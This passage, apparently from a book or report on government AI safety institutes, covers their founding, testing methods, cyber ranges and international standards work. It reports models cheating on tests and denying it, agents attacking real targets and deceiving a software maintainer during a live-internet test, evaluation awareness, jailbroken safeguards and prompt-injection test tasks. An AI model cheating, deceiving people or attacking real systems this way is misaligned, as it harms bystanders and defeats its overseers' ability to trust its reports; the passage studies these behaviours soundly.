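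The choice of NIST favoured written methods that many parties could accept. Biden's instructions to the agency mentioned "promoting consensus industry standards". At a workshop in November 2023, NIST (2023) described its approach as combining voluntary measures with standards and evaluation, and promised "a new measurement science for trustworthy AI". Companies had reason to feel comfortable with an agency that had worked with them for years and could not fine them. But consensus takes time, and NIST had no tradition of testing unreleased products in secret a few weeks before launch. Biden gave some of the most sensitive work to the Department of Energy, which had to develop tools for evaluating nuclear, chemical and biological threats from AI.

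Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer, as announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The institute also had a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies. Its members would help to write guidelines for red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management and the watermarking of AI-generated content, according to the department's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*. Many members built AI systems themselves, so they could contribute detailed knowledge but also had an interest in guidelines that suited their products.

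The US institute was short of money. In March 2024 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced up to $10 million to establish it. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff there that autumn, when the UK institute already had dozens of researchers.

The institute's strategy followed in May 2024, and the U.S. Department of Commerce summarised it in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The strategy started from two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute aimed to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support the institutions and communities working on it. The obstacles it listed included a lack of standard metrics for frontier AI and immature testing methods. It had also opened a base in the San Francisco Bay Area to recruit from the industry, a step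 towards the British model for a measurement agency with its roots near Washington.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano was the most prominent of these outside recruits. He had run the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models, and had helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback. He had also started a project for independent testing of frontier models, which became part of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). Few people had more experience of the work the institute wanted to do. He also had ties to effective altruism.

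In March 2024, before any official announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over the researcher's expected appointment. At least two unnamed sources, said to have direct knowledge of the matter, claimed that Raimondo herself had chosen him and that Commerce had rushed the hiring. Staff reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-term future deserves special moral priority, would damage the institute's objectivity.

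Christiano's appointment went ahead in April, and he became head of AI safety under Kelly. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes the official statement, which called the new leaders "the best in their fields". The headline is wrong about Christiano's role, since running the institute was Kelly's job.

Nobody has confirmed the reported revolt at NIST. Ars Technica found no public statement from any NIST employee who was thinking of leaving, and Commerce does not comment on staffing. On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers of *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment* disagreed about whether the story supported its headline, and one doubted that the sources worked at NIST. Many of these readers probably sympathised with Christiano, but the doubt was reasonable. The confirmed facts are that Raimondo's department appointed him and that a news outlet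 reported anonymous complaints.

Metrologists and alignment researchers still had good reasons to disagree. NIST counts "rigorous traceability" among its core skills. A shop's scales are traceable if an unbroken series of comparisons links them to a reference standard, with a known error at each step. No comparable reference exists for a model's tendency to deceive. Alignment researchers have to reason from incomplete experiments about systems that may not exist yet, which metrologists may see as speculation. But alignment researchers may worry that the danger could arrive before a well-established measure exists.

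Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the order's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He wrote elsewhere that the order's tight deadlines required quick hiring. But he understood why NIST scientists might be uneasy about a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models", and he wanted the institute to use the agency's strengths without remaking its mission.

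Congress made a better-documented complaint. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about planned research grants connected with the institute. According to VentureBeat, they criticised the agency for a lack of transparency and for not announcing a competition. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank that VentureBeat linked to the AI industry and effective altruism. The lawmakers were defending ordinary rules for spending public money, which apply whether or not the recipient is right about AI.

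### The two mandates side by side

The two institutes had similar names and were created in the same week, but their founders gave them different priorities. The table compares the UK founding document with the US institute's first mandate, its strategy and the tasks that Biden gave to NIST.

| Function | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Do fundamental safety research, especially where companies and universities do too little | Advance the science of AI safety; perform and coordinate technical research; provide test environments for outside researchers |
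| Testing | Develop and run its own evaluations of advanced systems, before and after release | Test advanced models, and write guidance that lets developers test their own |
| Standards | Support standardisation and good practice in evaluation | Help to develop standards for safety, security and testing, and for authenticating AI-generated content |
| Advice | Inform ministers, regulators and other governments; share findings with companies and the public where appropriate | Issue guidelines on evaluating and reducing risks; coordinate through the consortium and with allied institutes |

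The two lists overlap a good deal on research and testing. They differ most on standards, which were a supporting task in London and a central purpose in Washington. The institutes also had different audiences. British ministers wanted a team that could tell them what was coming, while NIST's guidelines were mainly for companies to use.

The British institute started as a research body, so a later turn towards standards would support the claim that government institutes drifted from research into rules. The American institute's mandate included standards from the day it was announced, so its later work on them is not evidence of drift.

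### Getting access to the models

Neither institute could do much testing before release unless developers gave it access to their models. Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to giving the UK institute pre-release access to their latest models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. The UK institute's founding document was more cautious. Companies had pledged "priority access" to the taskforce, and the government would "seek" the same for the institute.

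In April 2024 Politico reported that the arrangement was not working. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the story, only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without prior testing by the institute. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very ...". One online commenter claimed that people at the institute and at a developer had privately said other companies were sharing models, but outsiders could not check this.

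The difficulties Clark alluded to may include timing and secrecy. Developers often change a model until shortly before its release, so testers who start early may examine the wrong version, and those who start late may delay the launch. A company also has to trust outsiders with a valuable secret. But a promise of "access" commits a company to little if it doesn't specify the version, the length of the test and the consequences of a bad result. The episode gives some support to people who wanted legal duties from the start.

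On 29 August 2024, NIST announced agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic would let the US AI Safety Institute examine major new models before and after their public release. The institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The two institutes had agreed in April to develop compatible testing methods. The agreements with the companies were voluntary memoranda of understanding, and the companies kept the final decision on release.

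The smaller institute obtained written terms from two of the companies that had reportedly disappointed the larger one. Both companies are American, and the US government had already claimed the power to demand reports from them. That may have made a voluntary agreement more attractive, which would fit Araujo and colleagues' view that companies cooperate partly to avoid stronger enforcement. But no public evidence establishes why they signed.

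By November the UK institute had reported evaluating 16 models and working with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to test those companies' most advanced models. It also tested models already public, so the total does not show how many it examined before release.

The British government, by then under Labour, planned to give the institute a basis in law. The institute welcomed this as a step towards the "power and independence" it needed, and thought it would make clear to developers how they would work with the institute in the long term. A basis in law would make the institute harder to abolish, but its access would be guaranteed only if Parliament also required companies to provide it.

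## How the institutes test AI models

In autumn 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly tested two models before their public release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released on 22 October) and OpenAI's o1 (released on 5 December). Newer models have long since overtaken both, but the institutes published a detailed technical report on each test, and much of the method is still in use.

### One test from start to finish

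Anthropic gave the US and UK AI safety institutes access to a version of Claude for a limited period before its release. The institutes ran separate tests and helped each other improve their methods and interpret the findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The institutes examined four areas: biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. An area such as cyber-attacks is too broad to test directly, so the UK institute divided it into nine skills and tested six. The six included finding weaknesses in software and planning a long attack, but not tricking people into giving up access.

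The testers then needed tasks that a computer could mark. Specialists inside and outside the UK institute wrote 32 private cyber tasks, and the institute took another 15 from a public competition. Each task hides a "flag", usually a random string of characters, in a target system, and the model succeeds if it finds the flag. The public tasks came with data on how human competitors had done. The private tasks could resemble plausible misuse more closely, and were less likely to have appeared in the model's training data. Expert reviewers rated the difficulty of every task. An "apprentice" task requires the skills of someone with one to three years of professional experience. The scale went up to the abilities of a well-resourced nation state, but no task was rated above expert level.

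A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, which can act, the testers connect it to software that repeats three steps:

1. The software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools, and a record of what it has done so far.
2. The model replies with some reasoning and a proposed action, such as a command to run.
3. The software runs the command inside a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, and adds the result to the record.

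The loop ends when the agent solves the task or uses up its allowance of time or messages.

To avoid underrating Claude, staff first tested it on a separate set of tasks, read the results and corrected any prompts or tools that held it back. In the real test, Claude still sometimes found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous. UK staff counted those answers as correct.

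Testing a model without tools can understate its abilities. On multiple-choice questions about DNA and protein sequences, Claude did significantly worse than human experts on its own, but slightly better than them once the US institute let it write and run Python programs. UK staff also gave Claude hints or corrected its course on a few cyber tasks, to find out how little human help it needed.

The UK institute gave Claude ten attempts at each cyber task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure known as Pass@10. The measure suits hacking because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt has failed and try again. Claude solved 90 per cent of the 29 tasks at the level of a technical non-expert and 36 per cent of the 14 tasks at apprentice level.

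Those difficulty labels are a rough human baseline. The biology questions allowed a more direct comparison, because their designers had collected answers from PhD-level experts. The experts could decline to answer, but the US institute required the models to choose an answer, so it adjusted the experts' scores by crediting them with a random guess on every question they had skipped.

The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published their report four weeks after it, on 19 November. The UK institute kept its biology findings private. Both institutes warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or fit for release. They set no pass mark, so Anthropic had nothing to comply with. The exercise was closer to research than to inspection, although a regulator could later set a pass mark for the same tasks.

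### The o1 test and the removal of safeguards

For their second report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) compared o1 with Claude and three other models. The table gives the share of cyber tasks that o1 and Claude each solved at least once in ten attempts. Cybench is a public collection of 40 hacking challenges.

| Tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first report | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second report | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
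| Cybench (US institute) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% |
| Non-expert level (UK institute) | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| Apprentice level (UK institute) | 36% | 46% | 36% or 46% |

OpenAI's o1 did better than Claude on the American tasks and worse on the British non-expert ones, so a ranking of models by "hacking ability" depends on who chose the tasks. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Claude's score on apprentice-level tasks rose by ten percentage points between two reports published weeks apart. The second report had 13 tasks at this level, so each was worth nearly eight points. The institutes gave o1's score as 46 per cent in their summary and 36 per cent in their detailed results.

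The Cybench result is more reliable than the percentages alone suggest, because every model attempted the same challenges. o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency also read records of the attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were.

The testers again had little time. The early version of o1 made errors when using tools and formatting its output, so they had to adapt their agents to recover from them. The UK institute concluded that it could not determine the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities.

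OpenAI had also supplied a version without all the safeguards it planned for the public. Testers want such versions because they learn little about what a model can do if it refuses to help. Safeguards also fail, and the UK institute has repeatedly bypassed them with jailbreaks. A government needs to know what an attacker would gain by doing the same, or by stealing the model's weights and removing the safeguards. The institutes can then test the safeguards separately, as they did with Claude. However, readers may mistake a score obtained without safeguards for a measure of what any customer could do with the product.

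### Inspect

To run Cybench on o1, the US institute adapted the benchmark to work with Inspect, software that its British counterpart had developed for its own evaluations. Inspect is open source, so anyone may use and modify it. A tester supplies the tasks, the agent that will attempt them and a scoring rule, and Inspect handles the steps common to most evaluations, such as running and recording the attempts.

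By November 2024 other governments and some leading developers were using Inspect, according to the AI Safety Institute, which also released dozens of ready-made evaluations for it. Sharing software and evaluations makes it much easier to repeat somebody else's test or check a surprising result. In practice Inspect serves partly as a standard, though no committee had to agree on it and no law requires it. Testers still choose their own tasks, budgets and tools.

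Inspect is most useful for tests that a computer can run unattended. The UK institute combines these tests with red-teaming by specialists in a particular threat, and with uplift studies on novices or computer science students.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

By 2026 the UK institute's capture-the-flag challenges had become too easy for the best models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded on expert-level challenges 73 per cent of the time. No model could complete these challenges before April 2025.

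Even an expert challenge tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across several computers. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising whole attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. It let each agent use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

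Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated company had no security staff fighting back, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

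In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a later version of the same model. This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer can evidently change a model's abilities without renaming it, so a test result applies only to the version the institute tested.

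The May results included another kind of human baseline, called a time horizon. The institute estimated how long a cyber expert would need for each of its shorter tasks, then calculated the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and the two newest models then exceeded that trend as well.

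These estimates depend on rather few measurements. The institute had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimated times for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The institute also had to limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the allowance on the ranges, because without the limit models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

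### What ten attempts can support

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, using the conventional 95 per cent confidence interval. For six successes in ten, the range is about 26 to 88 per cent.

These ranges overlap so much that the two scores are weak evidence of improvement between April and May. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, chance alone would split the successes six to three or more unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. The later version was probably better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, but the scores do not establish that its success rate doubled. Smaller differences are even weaker evidence. In May the institute reported 3 successes in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, while Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5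 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier figure of 2 in 10.

Ten attempts are much better evidence that a model can complete the attack at all, for which a single success is enough. They can also support a rough warning about persistent attackers. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

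1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

Even if the true success rate were 7 per cent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But a real target might notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out, which the simulated company never did.

A run of failures is harder to interpret. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts has about a 6 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. The average number of completed steps helps because it distinguishes a model that nearly finished from one that made no progress. More attempts would make the estimates more precise but use more computing. The AI Security Institute later released a tool called optstop that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough. No number of attempts on one simulated network can establish how a model would do on a different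 one.

### Agents on the live internet

A success can also be misleading if the agent used a method the testers had forbidden. In July 2026 the UK institute looked for such cheating by five leading models on its cyber tests. All five had cheated, and most did not admit it when questioned, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

Later that month, agents went outside the test. The institute had given them access to the live internet so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour and reviewed what the agents had done, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

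The exercise consisted of 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive somebody responsible for the project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute considered this case its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

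Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That share should not be read as the model's normal rate, because the runs were not independent. Agents in later runs found and used material left over from an earlier run, and most of the actions came from one connected line of activity.

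The set-up partly explains what happened. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions implied that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the institute had run such agents without restricting their network access, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that they then attacked real targets. The institute accepted much of this, admitting that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

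But the set-up doesn't explain everything, since some agents behaved this way even when they had correct instructions for the task. The incident is good evidence that these models can deceive people to achieve an ordinary goal, though it is of little use for estimating how often they would do so elsewhere.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, having tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. Meanwhile, it had studied similar behaviour in simulation, where GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A simulation protects bystanders, but it may be easier for a model to recognise.

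### A harder network

The designers of The Last Ones planted weaknesses in it. For its next major test, the institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a network without any planted weaknesses. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences.

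On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved the simulation in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, but this is still far more reliable than anything the institute had reported in April.

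Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while a typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models developed and tested their own ideas about how to get in, and built or repaired tools along the way, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

The institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" (*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). That is reasonable as a statement about the models, since a larger budget or human help might have improved their performance, but less so as a guide to real companies. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. The test ran with the internet switched off, and an error in the network let the models reach internal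 systems from the start. The institute plans to correct the error and to test agents that start outside the network as well as inside it.

The Zero Energy range took months to build, and a model beat it the first time it was used. If a committee had adopted it as a standard, that standard would no longer have separated the strongest models from one another. Frontier testing has remained a research activity partly because testers have to keep inventing new tests. A range that every new model can beat could still serve as a legal threshold if legislators wanted to attach duties to any model that passes it.

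### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is less of a problem for tests of ability, because a model cannot complete a 32-step attack without the skill to do it, although it could hide an ability by failing on purpose. It is more of a problem for tests of what a model tends to do, because a model that recognises a test could behave well only until the test ends.

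Developers look for signs of evaluation awareness in the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Written reasoning can reveal awareness but cannot rule it out, since a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. In a revision of 9 September, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It told readers to consider its alignment results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

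The July incident raised the opposite possibility, that an agent might do harm because it mistakes the real world for a test. The institute called the evidence mixed and could not determine how far the agents had treated their situation as fictional. If the agents mistook real people for part of the exercise, their actions reveal less about how they would behave when the stakes were plainly real, though the people they targeted would have been in just as much danger.

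More realistic tests should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. Live internet access was one way to make them realistic, but the institute now has to justify each use.

### What happens after a result

The most direct benefit of testing a model before release is that the developer can still fix it. The UK institute has reportedly found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. Telling the company early makes such fixes possible, but it also means that the public usually learns of a problem later.

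Test results also reach people who defend other systems. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC urged British organisations to review their cyber defences immediately. It warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and advised disconnecting anything that did not need to be online, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had seen the findings before he called on 30 November for a clear line on human control of AI.

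The findings did not delay GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had put on sale about two weeks before the institute published them. The company replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. Both points are fair, but the institute could not have stopped the sale even if it had disagreed with them.

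## The international network and the writing of standards

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed that their institutes should cooperate on the science of AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) records a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. It lists voluntary steps for the signatories, such as exchanging evaluations and sharing information about models. The signatories also intended to promote international standards, so that aim predates the network.

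Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not become founding members of the network. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Kenya became one instead. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

They first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US institute as chair. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, they chose four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways to interpret test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. Governments and charities also promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual abuse imagery. The largest first-year sum, $3.8 million, was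 due to come through USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration closed in 2025.

The members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Few people would object to these criteria, but they don't specify how to carry out a test.

### The smaller institutes

A government could join the network without an institute. Australia took part for a year before it announced one, and Kenya joined without any published plans for one. India announced an institute in January 2025 but is not a member.

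| Country | Start | Home | Resources | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 23 staff | Coordination and guidance |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year | Research and testing |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10 to 20 billion won a year (planned), at least 30 staff | Research and testing |
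| Canada | November 2024 | Federal innovation ministry | C$50 million over five years | Research, partly through a partner institute |
| France | January 2025 | A group of existing public bodies | Staff of those bodies | Coordination of research and testing |
| India | January 2025 | Federal IT ministry | 200 million rupees to start | Research by universities and other partners |
| Australia | November 2025 | Federal industry department | A$29.9 million over four years | Testing and advice to government |

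Singapore, South Korea and Canada come closest to the British model of an institute with its own research programme. Japan's institute mainly connects ministries and agencies, and has written guides to evaluation and red-teaming. At 2025 exchange rates, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Australia each planned to spend very roughly US$5 million to US$15 million a year. Together, their budgets would be less than half the UK institute's. An institute of this size can't easily spend five months building a simulated company network, so it has much to gain from shared methods.

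### The joint tests

Before the San Francisco meeting, the network ran its first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the model's academic knowledge, command of several languages and tendency to make things up. They found that small differences in method could affect the results.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a second exercise, held in February 2025. Members translated questions into ten languages and put them to two models whose weights anyone could download. Another language model graded the answers. Its grades looked fairly consistent across languages, but human reviewers found errors in several, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also disagreed with one another, even within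 one language. For the cyber tests, members had agreed on common prompts and used the British software Inspect, which made the results quicker to review.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led tests on hacking. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States as a participant, but the country sent representatives to the network's meeting that month, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

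The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes three kinds of task in the fraud and leakage tests. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal money or data. The rest were vague or unintentionally risky requests, such as posting several messages, one of which contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so no real money or data was at risk.

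Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The larger model passed 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller model passed 14 to 35 per cent. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, some pass rates reached about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so this comparison is only suggestive.

An agent could fail the tests by doing harm, but also by refusing an innocent request or by not getting its tools to work on one of the vague tasks. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and the testers ran each combination of model and language only once. The results are therefore good evidence that these agents were unreliable, but they give little indication of which languages were safest.

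The most useful findings were about the method. Two further models acted as judges, and their verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks, usually because the models were too lenient. For example, when someone asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, the judges classified the task as harmless. People also disagreed about some cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Somebody has to decide what counts as a pass in such a case, and better software won't settle that question.

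Some agents also noticed they were in a simulation. One applied for a US Social Security number under an identity it had invented, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

In the hacking tests, the UK institute, Australia and the AI Office varied the settings to see how the results changed. More randomness in the output made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Doubling the allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes, though the testers warned that this might not hold for more capable models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms the AI Office's role, which means that a future enforcer of the AI Act was doing methodological research alongside institutes with no enforcement powers.

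### A new name and a first guide

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, attributed the name change to a "re-focus" of the group's priorities.

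The British and American governments describe the purpose of the renamed network differently. British ministers emphasise public trust, which they expect will help people adopt AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists reflecting American values, countering authoritarian influence and advocating for US interests among the US institute's aims. These aims don't prevent joint work on statistics, but they could make it harder to agree on what an agent should refuse to do.

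In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement and five open questions. Members agreed that evaluators should state their objectives in advance, report uncertainty and make their methods repeatable. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* includes the point that "Evaluations should be done for a reason". Governments had to write down points this basic, which suggests that the field is young. Members had not agreed on how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, or on how to test a complete AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

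The network finished its first guide in July 2026, when it met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can score. It covers the work from defining what to measure to correcting faults in the test. It recommends always scoring every model by the same criteria, but evaluators need not give every model the same prompt, because a model may do badly only because the wording doesn't suit it.

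The guide does not cover agents, red-teaming, studies of how far a model helps human users, tests of what a model tends to do, or the interpretation of results. In the pathogen example, the network has therefore agreed on how to run the biology exam but not the more informative trial with novices. NAAIMES itself warns that automation can favour whatever is easy to score by machine. Members chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

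### How a committee makes a standard

The network's guide is advice from a group of governments. Formal international standards mostly come from private organisations, above all the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint committee for AI is called SC 42. Each country has one member body and one vote, and the process runs roughly as follows:

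1. **Proposal:** a member body suggests a standard, and the committee votes on whether to start work.
2. **Drafting:** a working group of experts writes the text.
3. **Consensus:** member bodies comment, and the group revises the draft until no important party has a sustained objection. Consensus in this sense does not require unanimity.
4. **Vote:** the draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
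5. **Publication:** ISO and IEC sell the finished standard, and usually review it after five years.

A standard commonly takes about three years to develop. By August 2024, SC 42 had published 31 standards and was working on 35 more, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024). Most standards bodies had concentrated on terminology and AI in general, not on frontier models.

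A law can require companies to follow a standard, but the EU usually leaves standards voluntary. The Commission asks the European committees CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that fits a law, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company that uses another method has to show that it is good enough, so most companies have a strong reason to follow the standard.

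The Commission asked for AI Act standards on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by April 2025. The committees missed that deadline, and the work ran into 2026. Companies therefore had to prepare for legal duties without the standards meant to explain them. The EU relied on a separate Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

NIST can work faster because its guidance needs no vote by national delegations. It publishes a draft, invites comments and revises it. In its drafts on misuse risk, from July 2024 and January 2025, NIST advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect its weights from theft, measure the risk and deal with it before release. Its later draft on automated benchmarks became a starting point for the network's guide. In February 2026 the US institute launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led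 standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research on their security and identity. A bank, for example, needs a way to check whose agent is requesting a payment and what its owner has allowed it to do.

### Three ways to involve the institutes

Fort argues that safety institutes should contribute to standards because they combine technical expertise with government backing. She proposes three ways to do it, and the table shows her ratings of them.

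| Who takes part | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and test methods |
| The United States and China, possibly with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Procedures that build trust, such as incident response plans |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology and technical compatibility |

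Like-minded governments could agree quickly, but China and other countries outside the group might reject the result. A deal between the US and China would cover the two leading AI powers, but they would probably negotiate it in private. SC 42 has a broad membership that includes Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, but Fort thinks its members often lack deep AI expertise and could depend too much on industry. The institutes could correct this by advising their national delegations. This would be awkward for the AI Office, because the EU has no seat of its own on the committee.

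Fort based her ratings on judgement rather than measurement, and she thinks governments could use all three approaches at once. The network's guide most resembles the first approach, because a fairly small group wrote it without waiting for SC 42. Fort suggests that members could later submit such work to the committee. She expected the Seoul group to share values and priorities, but that is less certain now that the US institute openly treats the network as a place to advance national interests.

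### Whether the science is ready

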